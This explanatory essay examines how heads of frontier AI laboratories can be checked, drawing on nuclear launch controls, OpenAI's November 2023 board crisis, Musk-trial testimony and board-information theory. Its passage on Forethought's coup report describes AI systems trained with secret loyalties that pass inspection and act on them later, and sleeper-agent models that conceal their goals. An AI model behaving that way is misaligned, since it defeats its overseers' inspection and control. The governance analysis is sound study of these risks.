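# The apex insider problem: who can check the head of an AI laboratory?

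## What is the apex insider problem?

The apex insider problem is the difficulty of restraining a person who has legitimate access to a decisive technology and also controls the people and rules meant to limit such access. In nuclear policy, the standard case is the president of the United States, who alone can order a nuclear strike. In artificial intelligence, the problem concerns the chief executives and founders of frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Governments and companies have long guarded dangerous things against thieves, spies and disloyal employees, but most of their methods assume that the person in charge is acting in good faith.

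American missile launches follow a two-person rule, which means two authorised people must act together before a sensitive step can go ahead. Two officers staff each launch control centre, and neither can fire a missile alone. At Delta One, a historical Minuteman missile site that the National Park Service describes, the launch switches stood 12 feet apart, so nobody could turn both keys at once. Two dishonest officers in one centre would also fail, because a launch takes votes from two separate crews. "One crew can't launch by themselves," a code controller explains in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

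None of it restrains a valid order from the top. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The crews' job is then to turn their keys, and the voting system favours launch. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) counts five two-officer crews for each squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew has one vote, and two votes are enough to launch. This prevents one officer from starting a war alone, but it also means that one officer's refusal can't stop a launch. Even six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping it, if they made up three whole crews. Four refusals in four different crews would leave the squadron with one vote, though at Delta One the second vote could also come from an airborne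 command centre.

### What custody controls do

A custodian is anyone who physically or technically holds the dangerous thing. Missile crews are custodians, and so are engineers with access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Custody controls are the rules and devices that keep custodians from misusing what they hold. The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets out a mature set of these controls.

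The controls first split access. At least two people must be present, and each must have passed a reliability programme, know the task and be able to spot a wrong action promptly. If a maintenance team secures a door with two combination locks, no member may know both combinations. US Air Force doctrine also mentions permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters an authorised code.

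The next safeguard is a record. In one procedure, the maintenance team puts a numbered wire seal on the door and confirms the number with someone off site, both when closing the seal and when breaking it. The team receives its seals daily and may not keep spares on site, so an intruder who breaks one can't easily replace it.

Anyone who finds that a lone individual had the chance to tamper with a weapon must report it, and deviations must be reported immediately to "the appropriate supervisor". The Air Force does not present these rules as foolproof. The current text aims to minimise and detect opportunities for a lone individual to perform an unauthorised procedure, whereas the US Air Force's earlier *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) aimed to make sure that a lone individual "cannot" perform one.

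All three steps depend on the person at the end of the reporting line. The supervisor has to act on the report, and the official who can change the rule has to change it for good reasons. The US Air Force instruction explicitly gives that authority to the chain of command. Commanders authorise the members of a two-person team, and waiver requests go up the chain. The ban on deliberately arming or launching a weapon lifts for emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority", and designers are to treat targeting data from national command channels as valid on receipt. This makes sense for a nuclear force, because a deterrent would be weaker if crews could reopen every order, but it leaves no one higher to receive a report about the person at the top.

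Proposals for AI laboratories follow the same pattern. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to seize power, recommends dividing model development among separate teams, having several people review all the code, and logging the use of any model that lacks safety restrictions. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and storing copies in several safe places, so that later tampering would show. These measures are familiar, but the report makes the unusual demand that they work even against the most senior people in the company.

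### The person at the top

The US government defines insider risk as the threat that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security (quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, 2026). This definition doesn't depend on rank, so the head of an organisation can be an insider. In practice, the head is hard to check because the security staff who look for insider threats work for the head.

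An apex insider is an insider in that position. The term is descriptive and implies nothing about character or intent. A scrupulous founder and a ruthless one may hold exactly the same powers, and a scrupulous one can still do harm through haste or bad judgement, which the word "unwittingly" already covers. Four powers set such a person apart from other insiders:

- appointing the overseers;
- controlling what they learn;
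- rewriting the rules;
- dismissing those who object.

Overseers who owe their positions to the person they oversee may be reluctant to oppose that person, or may simply share the same outlook. A shared outlook is harder to judge from outside. At the AI laboratory Anthropic, the founders helped select the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

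The head of a laboratory can keep even an honest overseer from acting by withholding information. A safety committee, for example, cannot object to a model it has never heard of. Forethought noted in April 2025 that no rule required companies to publicly disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to tell how well a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

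Rewriting the rules rarely looks like an abuse at the time. A chief executive might ask for unmonitored access to a powerful model and say that logging slows work down or creates legal liability, two justifications that Forethought expects. Either could be sincere, and an employee who suspects otherwise has to dispute a plausible business reason with the person who gave it.

That employee can still refuse, resign or go public. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, which advocates harder scrutiny of the industry, counts staff who object loudly, and sometimes quit, among the forces that hold laboratories to account, partly because the companies fear losing people they need. The power to dismiss staff makes objecting riskier, and a laboratory would lose less by dismissing an objector if AI systems could do that person's work.

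Most chief executives have some of these powers, and a company could hardly run if they did not. Someone who can dismiss engineers but not directors, or who writes the safety policy but cannot hide breaches of it, still has a check above them. The problem grows as one person holds more of the four powers. Adding another overseer helps only if that overseer is trustworthy in turn, a difficulty known as the oversight regress.

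### Why the question arises at AI laboratories

Many businesses have powerful chief executives, and nobody expects those businesses to adopt the safeguards that stop one member of a missile crew from launching alone. The reason to apply such safeguards to AI laboratories is Forethought's central claim that the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar define a coup as an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group or even one person, and they think an AI-enabled coup is possible in established democracies.

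The report's argument starts from the fact that even dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse, so a plot that needs thousands of them is fragile. AI that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking could remove this dependence by three routes. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. They could have systems trained with secret loyalties, which would pass inspection and act on those loyalties later. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves while everyone else used weaker ones. A laboratory's chief executive has authority over how the company trains its models and who may use them, and so is well placed to take the last two routes. This is why the report concludes that the gravest threat to a laboratory's security comes from insiders, "especially senior executives".

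One obvious objection is that this is speculation, since no laboratory head is known to have attempted anything of the kind. The report relies heavily on invented scenarios, such as one in which a fictional project leader called Nathan Reeves turns the army's robots on the White House. Some elements of these scenarios have real precedents. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that conceal their goals until they can act on them, and there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions. Neither precedent involves the head of an AI company, though. Forethought also concedes that all three routes need AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that the deception then achievable through training was basic and easy to discover. Its ranking of suspects is therefore based on a judgement about who would have the opportunity,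 not on evidence of how any of them has behaved.

The reply is a stronger argument against alarm than against preparation. A clean record is weak evidence when nobody has had the means to seize power. Forethought wants safeguards in place before those means exist, because a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of them, and some leaders might be tempted only if they saw an easy opening. Its critics can fairly answer that safeguards have drawbacks too. Forethought expects many of them to slow research, and it has no settled view on which rules would work best.

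The apex insider problem can arise without anyone plotting a coup. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. A bad release decision could do harm even if the person making it meant well.

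### Boards, and three kinds of check

Forethought's proposed remedies include a conventional one, a strong and independent board of directors. The board is legally responsible for overseeing a company. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, set that person's pay, approve the largest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive if enough of them vote to. The chief executive runs the company from day to day and often sits on the board. Most directors work part-time, and much of what they know about the company comes from papers that the chief executive's staff prepare.

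On paper, then, a chief executive answers to a board. How well the board can check the chief executive depends on who chooses the directors and whose interests they must serve. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes every director of the commercial arm, but many of the Foundation's own directors also sit on that board. At Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the trust can choose four of the seven directors, and the founders control the other three seats through their 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote.

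The United States has little public oversight to back up these boards. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions.

A board, or anyone else with authority over a chief executive, can delay a decision, veto it or remove the person who made it. Delay is the mildest of these, since it leaves the leader and the plan in place while others find out more. Robert Kehler, a former commander, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called a command centre without warning and ordered a nuclear strike, officers would probably ask questions and call a conference of advisers before doing anything else. Wiblin describes a draft federal AI bill, which he says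 Anthropic had circulated, that would let the government obtain a court order to stop the training of a dangerous model. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. Wiblin objects that this power would be very hard to use. Even if it were used, the delay would protect nobody unless it led to a firmer decision.

A veto blocks a particular act but leaves the leader in office. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, can veto the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This limits a chief executive who otherwise makes the final call, but a power over releases does not obviously cover a model that the company keeps for internal use. Forethought warns that internal models that carry out AI research could pose a significant coup risk too. A veto also needs a rule that requires decisions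 to be brought to whoever holds the veto. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic to refer release decisions to its board.

Removal is the most far-reaching check because it takes away all four powers at once, including the power to undo any veto or delay, and a board can use it without foreseeing the particular harm. A leader also has the most reason to fight it, and the fight may continue after the vote. Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, left the company in November 2026. *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era* (Whitehead and Nash, 2026) treats his departure as a resignation following a boardroom intervention, while Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* calls it a removal. Mint's columnist had welcomed the news one week and was writing about Huang's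 return the next. Something similar had happened at OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later he was on his way back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

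## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive in November 2023?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power and the votes to dismiss Sam Altman, but he returned within five days because nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to employ them. The directors had no committed successor and gave almost no public explanation for the dismissal.

### The board's legal power

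In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the whole group, including the commercial subsidiary behind ChatGPT. The nonprofit's directors were responsible for its mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and had no duty to maximise profit. Microsoft owned a minority stake in the subsidiary, which did not give it a seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had chosen this structure to keep investors from taking control.

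Three of the board's six members worked at the company: Altman, its president and chairman Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority was four, and Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote for their own removal, so the other four all had to agree. If three directors had not recently left, the board would have had nine members and those four votes would have been one short.

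To dismiss Altman, the independent directors therefore needed all their own votes and that of Sutskever, who was supposed to oversee Altman and also worked for him. This majority was new, as Sutskever had been closer to Altman's side only weeks earlier. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and that at one point he had supported the idea. Toner had just published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic.

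### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Altman of the decision on a video call at about noon the next day, minutes before it took effect. Microsoft had little notice. In a public statement, the directors accused him of being "not consistently candid" with the board but gave no details, Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO*. They also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers resigned too.

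By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, then missed the deadline for a deal. Altman later texted Murati to ask why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati and two other senior executives were now pushing for a new board, and Murati had rehired Altman. The directors looked for someone else to run the company, but two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, reportedly turned them down.

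The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI leaders. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about the proposal. He said Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, but the press reported at the time that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to negotiate. These accounts could both be true if the interest faded quickly. The talks did not lead to a merger.

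The board eventually chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Murati warned Altman by text that night that things looked "Directionally very bad" and that the directors were convinced he had to go. Dozens of employees responded to Shear's appointment by announcing that they would resign. Shear said he would start an investigation into why the board had dismissed Altman, so even the directors' appointee apparently wanted a fuller explanation.

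On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research group, and Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee. OpenAI staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft en masse unless the board resigned. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

Published counts of the signatures differ, probably because people kept signing. Particle News' *Musk and Altman trade new blows* gives roughly 738, Field gives more than 750, and another count is 745 of 770 employees. By any of these counts, more than 95 per cent of the staff signed.

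The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive on Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chairman, along with the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an internal investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

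No rule forced the board to reinstate Altman. Four directors remained after he and Brockman lost their seats, so the other three could still have outvoted Sutskever when he changed sides.

### What the Musk trial settled

Much of the detail about these five days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a moneymaking business, and he sought $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm. He also wanted Altman removed from the leadership, according to a report from the trial, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). A magistrate judge had ruled that Altman's dismissal was relevant to the case, so lawyers could question the people involved under oath.

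Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. OpenAI had argued that Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed four years after his last contribution, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026). The judge said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

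The court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises to Musk, and his claim did not cover whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. The testimony is still better evidence than anonymous press accounts, because the witnesses were under oath and opposing lawyers could question them. But most of them had something to gain or lose. Sutskever and Murati each run an AI company, and Sutskever still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion. Musk owned a competitor. Altman, answering former colleagues who had described him as dishonest, told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Taylor, who joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, testified that Altman had been "forthright" with him and the other directors.

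### Money and loyalty

Dismissing a chief executive ends their authority under the company's rules, but it does not oblige staff to stay or investors to keep buying shares. In November 2023, Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of shares from OpenAI's staff that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times the $29 billion valuation that Robison reported. The dismissal put the sale at risk, and the sale went ahead once Altman was back. Any employee who hoped to sell therefore had a financial reason to want him reinstated, whatever the board knew about him.

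It is hard to say how many people acted on that reason. When Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had worried about losing his shares that weekend, he answered, "I was not concerned," and his own lawyer told him not to say what they had been worth. But Sutskever was a very wealthy founder, so his answer is weak evidence about several hundred employees. A purely financial motive also doesn't fully explain the letter. Anyone who moved to Microsoft would have helped wreck the company whose shares they wanted to sell. They would have lost money unless Microsoft made up the difference, so the threat made most financial sense for people who expected never to carry it out.

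Hundreds of employees showed affection for Altman in an online campaign of heart symbols, and many posted the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But signing the letter was not a reliable sign of loyalty. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who held back would have stood out, and Altman might soon be in charge again. Toner was on the losing side and may have preferred to think that fear had beaten her, but people with serious complaints about Altman did sign, including Murati. In 2022 she had written to him that "constant panic" was producing "chaos and churn". The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported her testimony that he had at times been deceptive with her and others.

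### Fear of collapse

Sutskever and Murati gave the same reason for wanting Altman back: they thought OpenAI would fall apart without him.

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, and he testified in his deposition that he thought at the time that Altman should be dismissed. He then stayed offline for the weekend and at first didn't know about Microsoft's plans or the staff revolt. By Monday he had signed the letter, which he described at trial as a "Hail Mary", according to Observer. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he told the court. His opinion of Altman had changed much less than his view of the harm the dismissal would do. At the same trial he repeated his old complaint that a company whose executives lack correct information cannot reach "any grand goal".

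Accounts differ on whether Murati changed sides. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her, and that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. Toner told the court that both executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Murati says she gave honest feedback when the board asked for it and never wanted Altman to go. In a message to staff quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), she wrote that she had "fought the actions aggressively". At trial she called her concerns "completely management related" and said she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

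The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. A senior manager can document her boss's failings without wanting the board to sack him. But Murati's account is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that he and she had discussed removing Altman, or with her agreement to take over from him.

Toner was scathing about what Murati did next. She testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati failed to see that her own support would have made it legitimate. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner was partly responsible for the failure and had every reason to spread the blame, but her point about Murati's influence is a good one because of how a fear of collapse works.

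Employees have little reason to leave a company if they expect their colleagues to stay, but a strong reason if they expect everyone else to go, since their jobs and shares will soon be worth very little. The expectation of collapse can therefore cause one, even if nobody wanted it at first. In such a situation people look for a signal of what everyone else will do. OpenAI's staff got a very clear one when Mira Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, put her name first on a letter demanding his return.

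Murati replied in June 2026 in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). Chang repeated Toner's remark about the wind and asked what would have happened if Murati had not acted as she did. "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded," Murati said. She was assessing her own intervention, which she described as restoring stability and keeping the team together. Toner's complaint depends on whether OpenAI could have survived under a different chief executive with Murati's open support. Chang did not ask about that, and nobody tried it, so Murati's answer can't settle the question.

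### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, but OpenAI could not easily do without Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in cash and computing credits. OpenAI was trying to build ever larger systems, and Sutskever told the court, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* includes his testimony and a 2022 email in which Nadella complained of spending so much without "control of destiny". Nadella wanted a new agreement that would give Microsoft OpenAI's know-how as well as a financial return.

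The offer to hire everyone removed most of the risk of leaving. Staff could move as a group and keep Altman as their leader, instead of having to look for jobs one by one or trust that their colleagues would follow.

It also weakened the directors' most drastic option, which was to let OpenAI die. Murati told Altman by text that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi", meaning artificial general intelligence, the better-than-human AI that OpenAI was founded to build. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that moment his answer was "definitely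 'No'".

Toner's position had some logic, because a charity that exists to make a technology safe should be willing to close if staying open makes the technology more dangerous. After Microsoft's offer, though, closing OpenAI would probably have moved Altman and most of the researchers to a company with no nonprofit board above it, where their work would have continued beyond the directors' control. This is an inference from the choices the directors faced, but it would explain why people who reportedly did not mind an exodus gave way when one was about to happen.

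Microsoft also had a say in who replaced the departing directors. Nadella acknowledged in court that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for OpenAI if Altman returned. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described this input as suggestions. OpenAI's directors could in principle have ignored it, but Microsoft had just offered to employ their entire workforce.

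However, the records show Murati, the board's own interim chief executive, inviting Microsoft in, rather than Microsoft running the revolt from outside. In the messages that Field describes, Murati does most of the writing and Nadella relatively little. She told Altman she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". She also asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk. Some researchers could therefore have found work elsewhere without Microsoft's help.

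### No successor and no allies

A board that plans to replace a chief executive would normally choose a successor and prepare the company's main backers. OpenAI's directors had recruited Murati as interim chief executive without gaining her support, and they had prepared almost nobody else. Murati said in the June 2026 interview that "there wasn't any transition plan", and that in hindsight she would have taken more time to understand what was supposed to happen next.

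Secrecy was part of the reason the board failed. Sutskever said he kept his memo from Altman because "he would just find a way to make them disappear", referring to the discussions about Altman's conduct. Anyone the directors told in advance might have warned Altman. By keeping quiet, they were able to vote before he found out, but this also meant that by Friday afternoon hardly anyone outside the board was ready to defend the decision. Any board that wants to remove a powerful founder faces the same difficulty, because the likely successors, the senior staff and the biggest investor all work closely with the founder, and the board can't win their support without revealing its plan.

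The board's other mistakes were avoidable. Sutskever said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters", and at trial he added that it had taken "legal advice that wasn't very good". Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind it. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour, which needed explaining but was hard to fit into a short announcement. The directors could also have decided before the weekend whether to reinstate Altman or stand firm. By negotiating his return and then appointing Shear, they gave staff reason to think that more pressure would work.

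### Two readings of the outcome

One interpretation is that Altman overpowered the board that was supposed to oversee him. He insisted that the directors who had supported his removal resign, and three of the four did. Investors had drawn up a list of replacement directors before the board gave way, and Altman returned to a board that he and his backers had helped to negotiate. On this view, the staff were never an independent check, because their jobs and the value of their shares depended on the company he had led. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to make her reinstate him (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever later said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing that person will be like "choosing between different politicians".

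Defenders of the staff argue that the board was reckless and that employees were right to resist it. On their account, four people dismissed the head of a major company in haste, gave employees no reasons they could assess and considered handing the business to a competitor. One of the four thought the company's destruction could serve the mission. The staff stopped them using only their freedom to resign. Overseers can be wrong too, the defenders argue, and only the staff were both willing and able to resist the board. OpenAI's lawyer took a similar line when questioning Sutskever, asking how often Toner and McCauley came to the office and whether Toner had ties to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to the husband of an Anthropic founder. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of the connection, so his answers are not evidence that it affected her vote.

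Neither Altman's power nor the board's haste and silence fully explains the failure. Altman could not make anyone sign the staff letter, and a leader with complete control would not have accepted an investigation, months without a board seat and the continued presence of D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him. Most of the staff could judge how badly the board had behaved but not whether it was right about Altman, since they had not seen its evidence. If haste and silence were the problem, the remedy was to demand time and an explanation, but the letter demanded the directors' resignations.

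The board's critics have the stronger argument about how it handled the dismissal. Sutskever, who helped carry it out, and Murati, who agreed to step in afterwards, both faulted the process. The board was so poorly prepared that its failure reveals less about other boards. A well-prepared board might have succeeded, although it would still have faced the share sale and Microsoft's offer. Altman and Murati largely agree on who should control OpenAI. Altman testified that the founders did not want a single person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", and Murati said in June 2026 that decision-making "should not hinge on one person". The board existed to put this principle into practice, but when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave with him.

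## How much can a chief executive control what the board knows?

A chief executive can control most of what the board knows, because part-time directors learn about the company mainly from the person they supervise. Two former OpenAI directors have testified that Sam Altman left them uninformed about important matters. Altman rejects their description of him as dishonest, and the evidence is much stronger for some of the alleged omissions than for others.

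### Why directors depend on the person they supervise

Many outside directors have full-time jobs elsewhere and see the company mainly at board meetings, where the people who brief them usually report to the chief executive. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he saw Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, at the company about as often as the board met, and he did not think Helen Toner, another director, attended every meeting in person. Both seemed to him to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations, though he found this hard to assess.

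The economists Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, doubt that a board could keep itself informed by ordering the chief executive to disclose everything important and punishing any failure to do so. They argue that directors who spend little time in the company may not know what information they need. Such directors can't easily punish a chief executive for leaving out a fact they have never heard of.

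### The theory of friendly boards

Adams and Ferreira also explain why a chief executive might tell a strict board less than a lenient one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. Monitoring here means imposing the board's own choice when the two disagree.
2. Chief executives like advice, which improves their decisions and leaves them in charge. They dislike monitoring because they value control, and because subordinates may lose respect for a leader whom the board has overruled.
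3. The board does both jobs better when it knows more, and it depends on the chief executive for much of that knowledge.
4. Sharing information therefore brings better advice, but it also makes the board more likely to intervene.
5. An independent board is more willing to intervene, so beyond a certain degree of independence the chief executive stops sharing.

In the model, the chief executive shares information when G ≥ p × (B − E). G is the gain from better advice, and B is how much the chief executive values control. The term p is how much sharing raises the chance that the board takes over the decision, and it grows in proportion to the board's independence. E is the small benefit to the chief executive of knowing that an informed board will choose well if it takes over.

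Suppose that Anna, a chief executive, must decide which of many possible products to launch. If she decides alone, she expects to lose 3 units of value because of her uncertainty. If she shares what she knows, the board's advice reduces that loss to 1 unit, so G is 2. An informed board that took over would eliminate the remaining loss, so E is 1. Anna values control at 145 units, so a takeover would leave her 145 − 1 = 144 units worse off. Telling a fully independent board raises the chance of a takeover by 1 in 36, which gives her an expected loss of 144 ÷ 36 = 4 units. That exceeds the 2 units she would gain from the board's advice, so she keeps quiet. With a board half as independent, the chance rises by only 1 in 72. Her expected loss falls to 2 units, which the gain from advice just offsets, so she shares.

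These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's equations and illustrate why shareholders might prefer the lenient board. Suppose Anna's taste for pet projects costs shareholders another quarter of a unit whenever she makes the decision. If the board has no other source of information, shareholders lose about 3.2 units on average with the strict board and about 1.2 with the lenient one.

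Adams and Ferreira conclude that greater independence will not improve a board unless the directors also get better access to information. Another option is to split the board's two jobs, advising and supervising, between separate bodies, as Germany does with its management and supervisory boards. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive then tells the advisers everything, because they can't overrule anyone. A chief executive who values control highly tells the supervisors nothing, so they rely on what they find out for themselves.

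The theory is less reassuring for an AI laboratory than for an ordinary company. An ordinary company may lose only a little if a friendly board lets a mediocre project through. A board that exists to stop a rare but disastrous decision loses more than it gains by becoming friendlier, because it gets more information by becoming less willing to act on it. The model also covers only withholding information, whereas OpenAI's former directors allege false statements too. Adams and Ferreira say it would be difficult to test how much information managers share with their boards.

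### What OpenAI's former directors say they did not know

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. According to Fortune (2024), she also said that he always had a convenient excuse when directors raised concerns. She was not under oath, and she had lost her board seat in the dispute.

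Bret Taylor, who became chairman when Altman returned, responded on OpenAI's behalf. He said that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. That conclusion is about why the directors dismissed Altman, so it doesn't settle whether he had kept them informed. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, testified that he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. But he said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Lawrence Summers, the two new directors who oversaw it.

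The best-supported omission is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in 2024 that the board learned about it on Twitter, and she repeated under oath that the directors had found out through social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

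Taylor and Summers replied publicly in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They were arguing that the launch had looked minor, not that the board knew about it. The argument is reasonable, since few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Altman was also not the only board member who stayed silent. Sutskever and Greg Brockman sat on the same board and, as chief scientist and president, almost certainly knew about the launch.

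Toner said that Altman did not disclose his involvement with the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had put the fund in his name for speed, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no financial stake in it. If that is right, Altman gained little by not disclosing the arrangement, but the directors needed to know about it before they could check whether he stood to benefit.

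**Safety approvals.** Toner also said in the podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". Futurism reported that Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Her testimony is sworn, first-hand evidence of what Altman told a senior executive, but not of what he told the directors.

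Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Her account suggests that the review process could fail, but it doesn't show that Altman hid the failure. Ortutay and O'Brien report only a general response from Altman, who disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest.

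**Outside investments.** Some of the directors who dismissed Altman felt they knew too little about his startup holdings to tell how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint also published in April 2026. The directors' complaint had some effect. The new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts of interest and said it had strengthened its policy on them.

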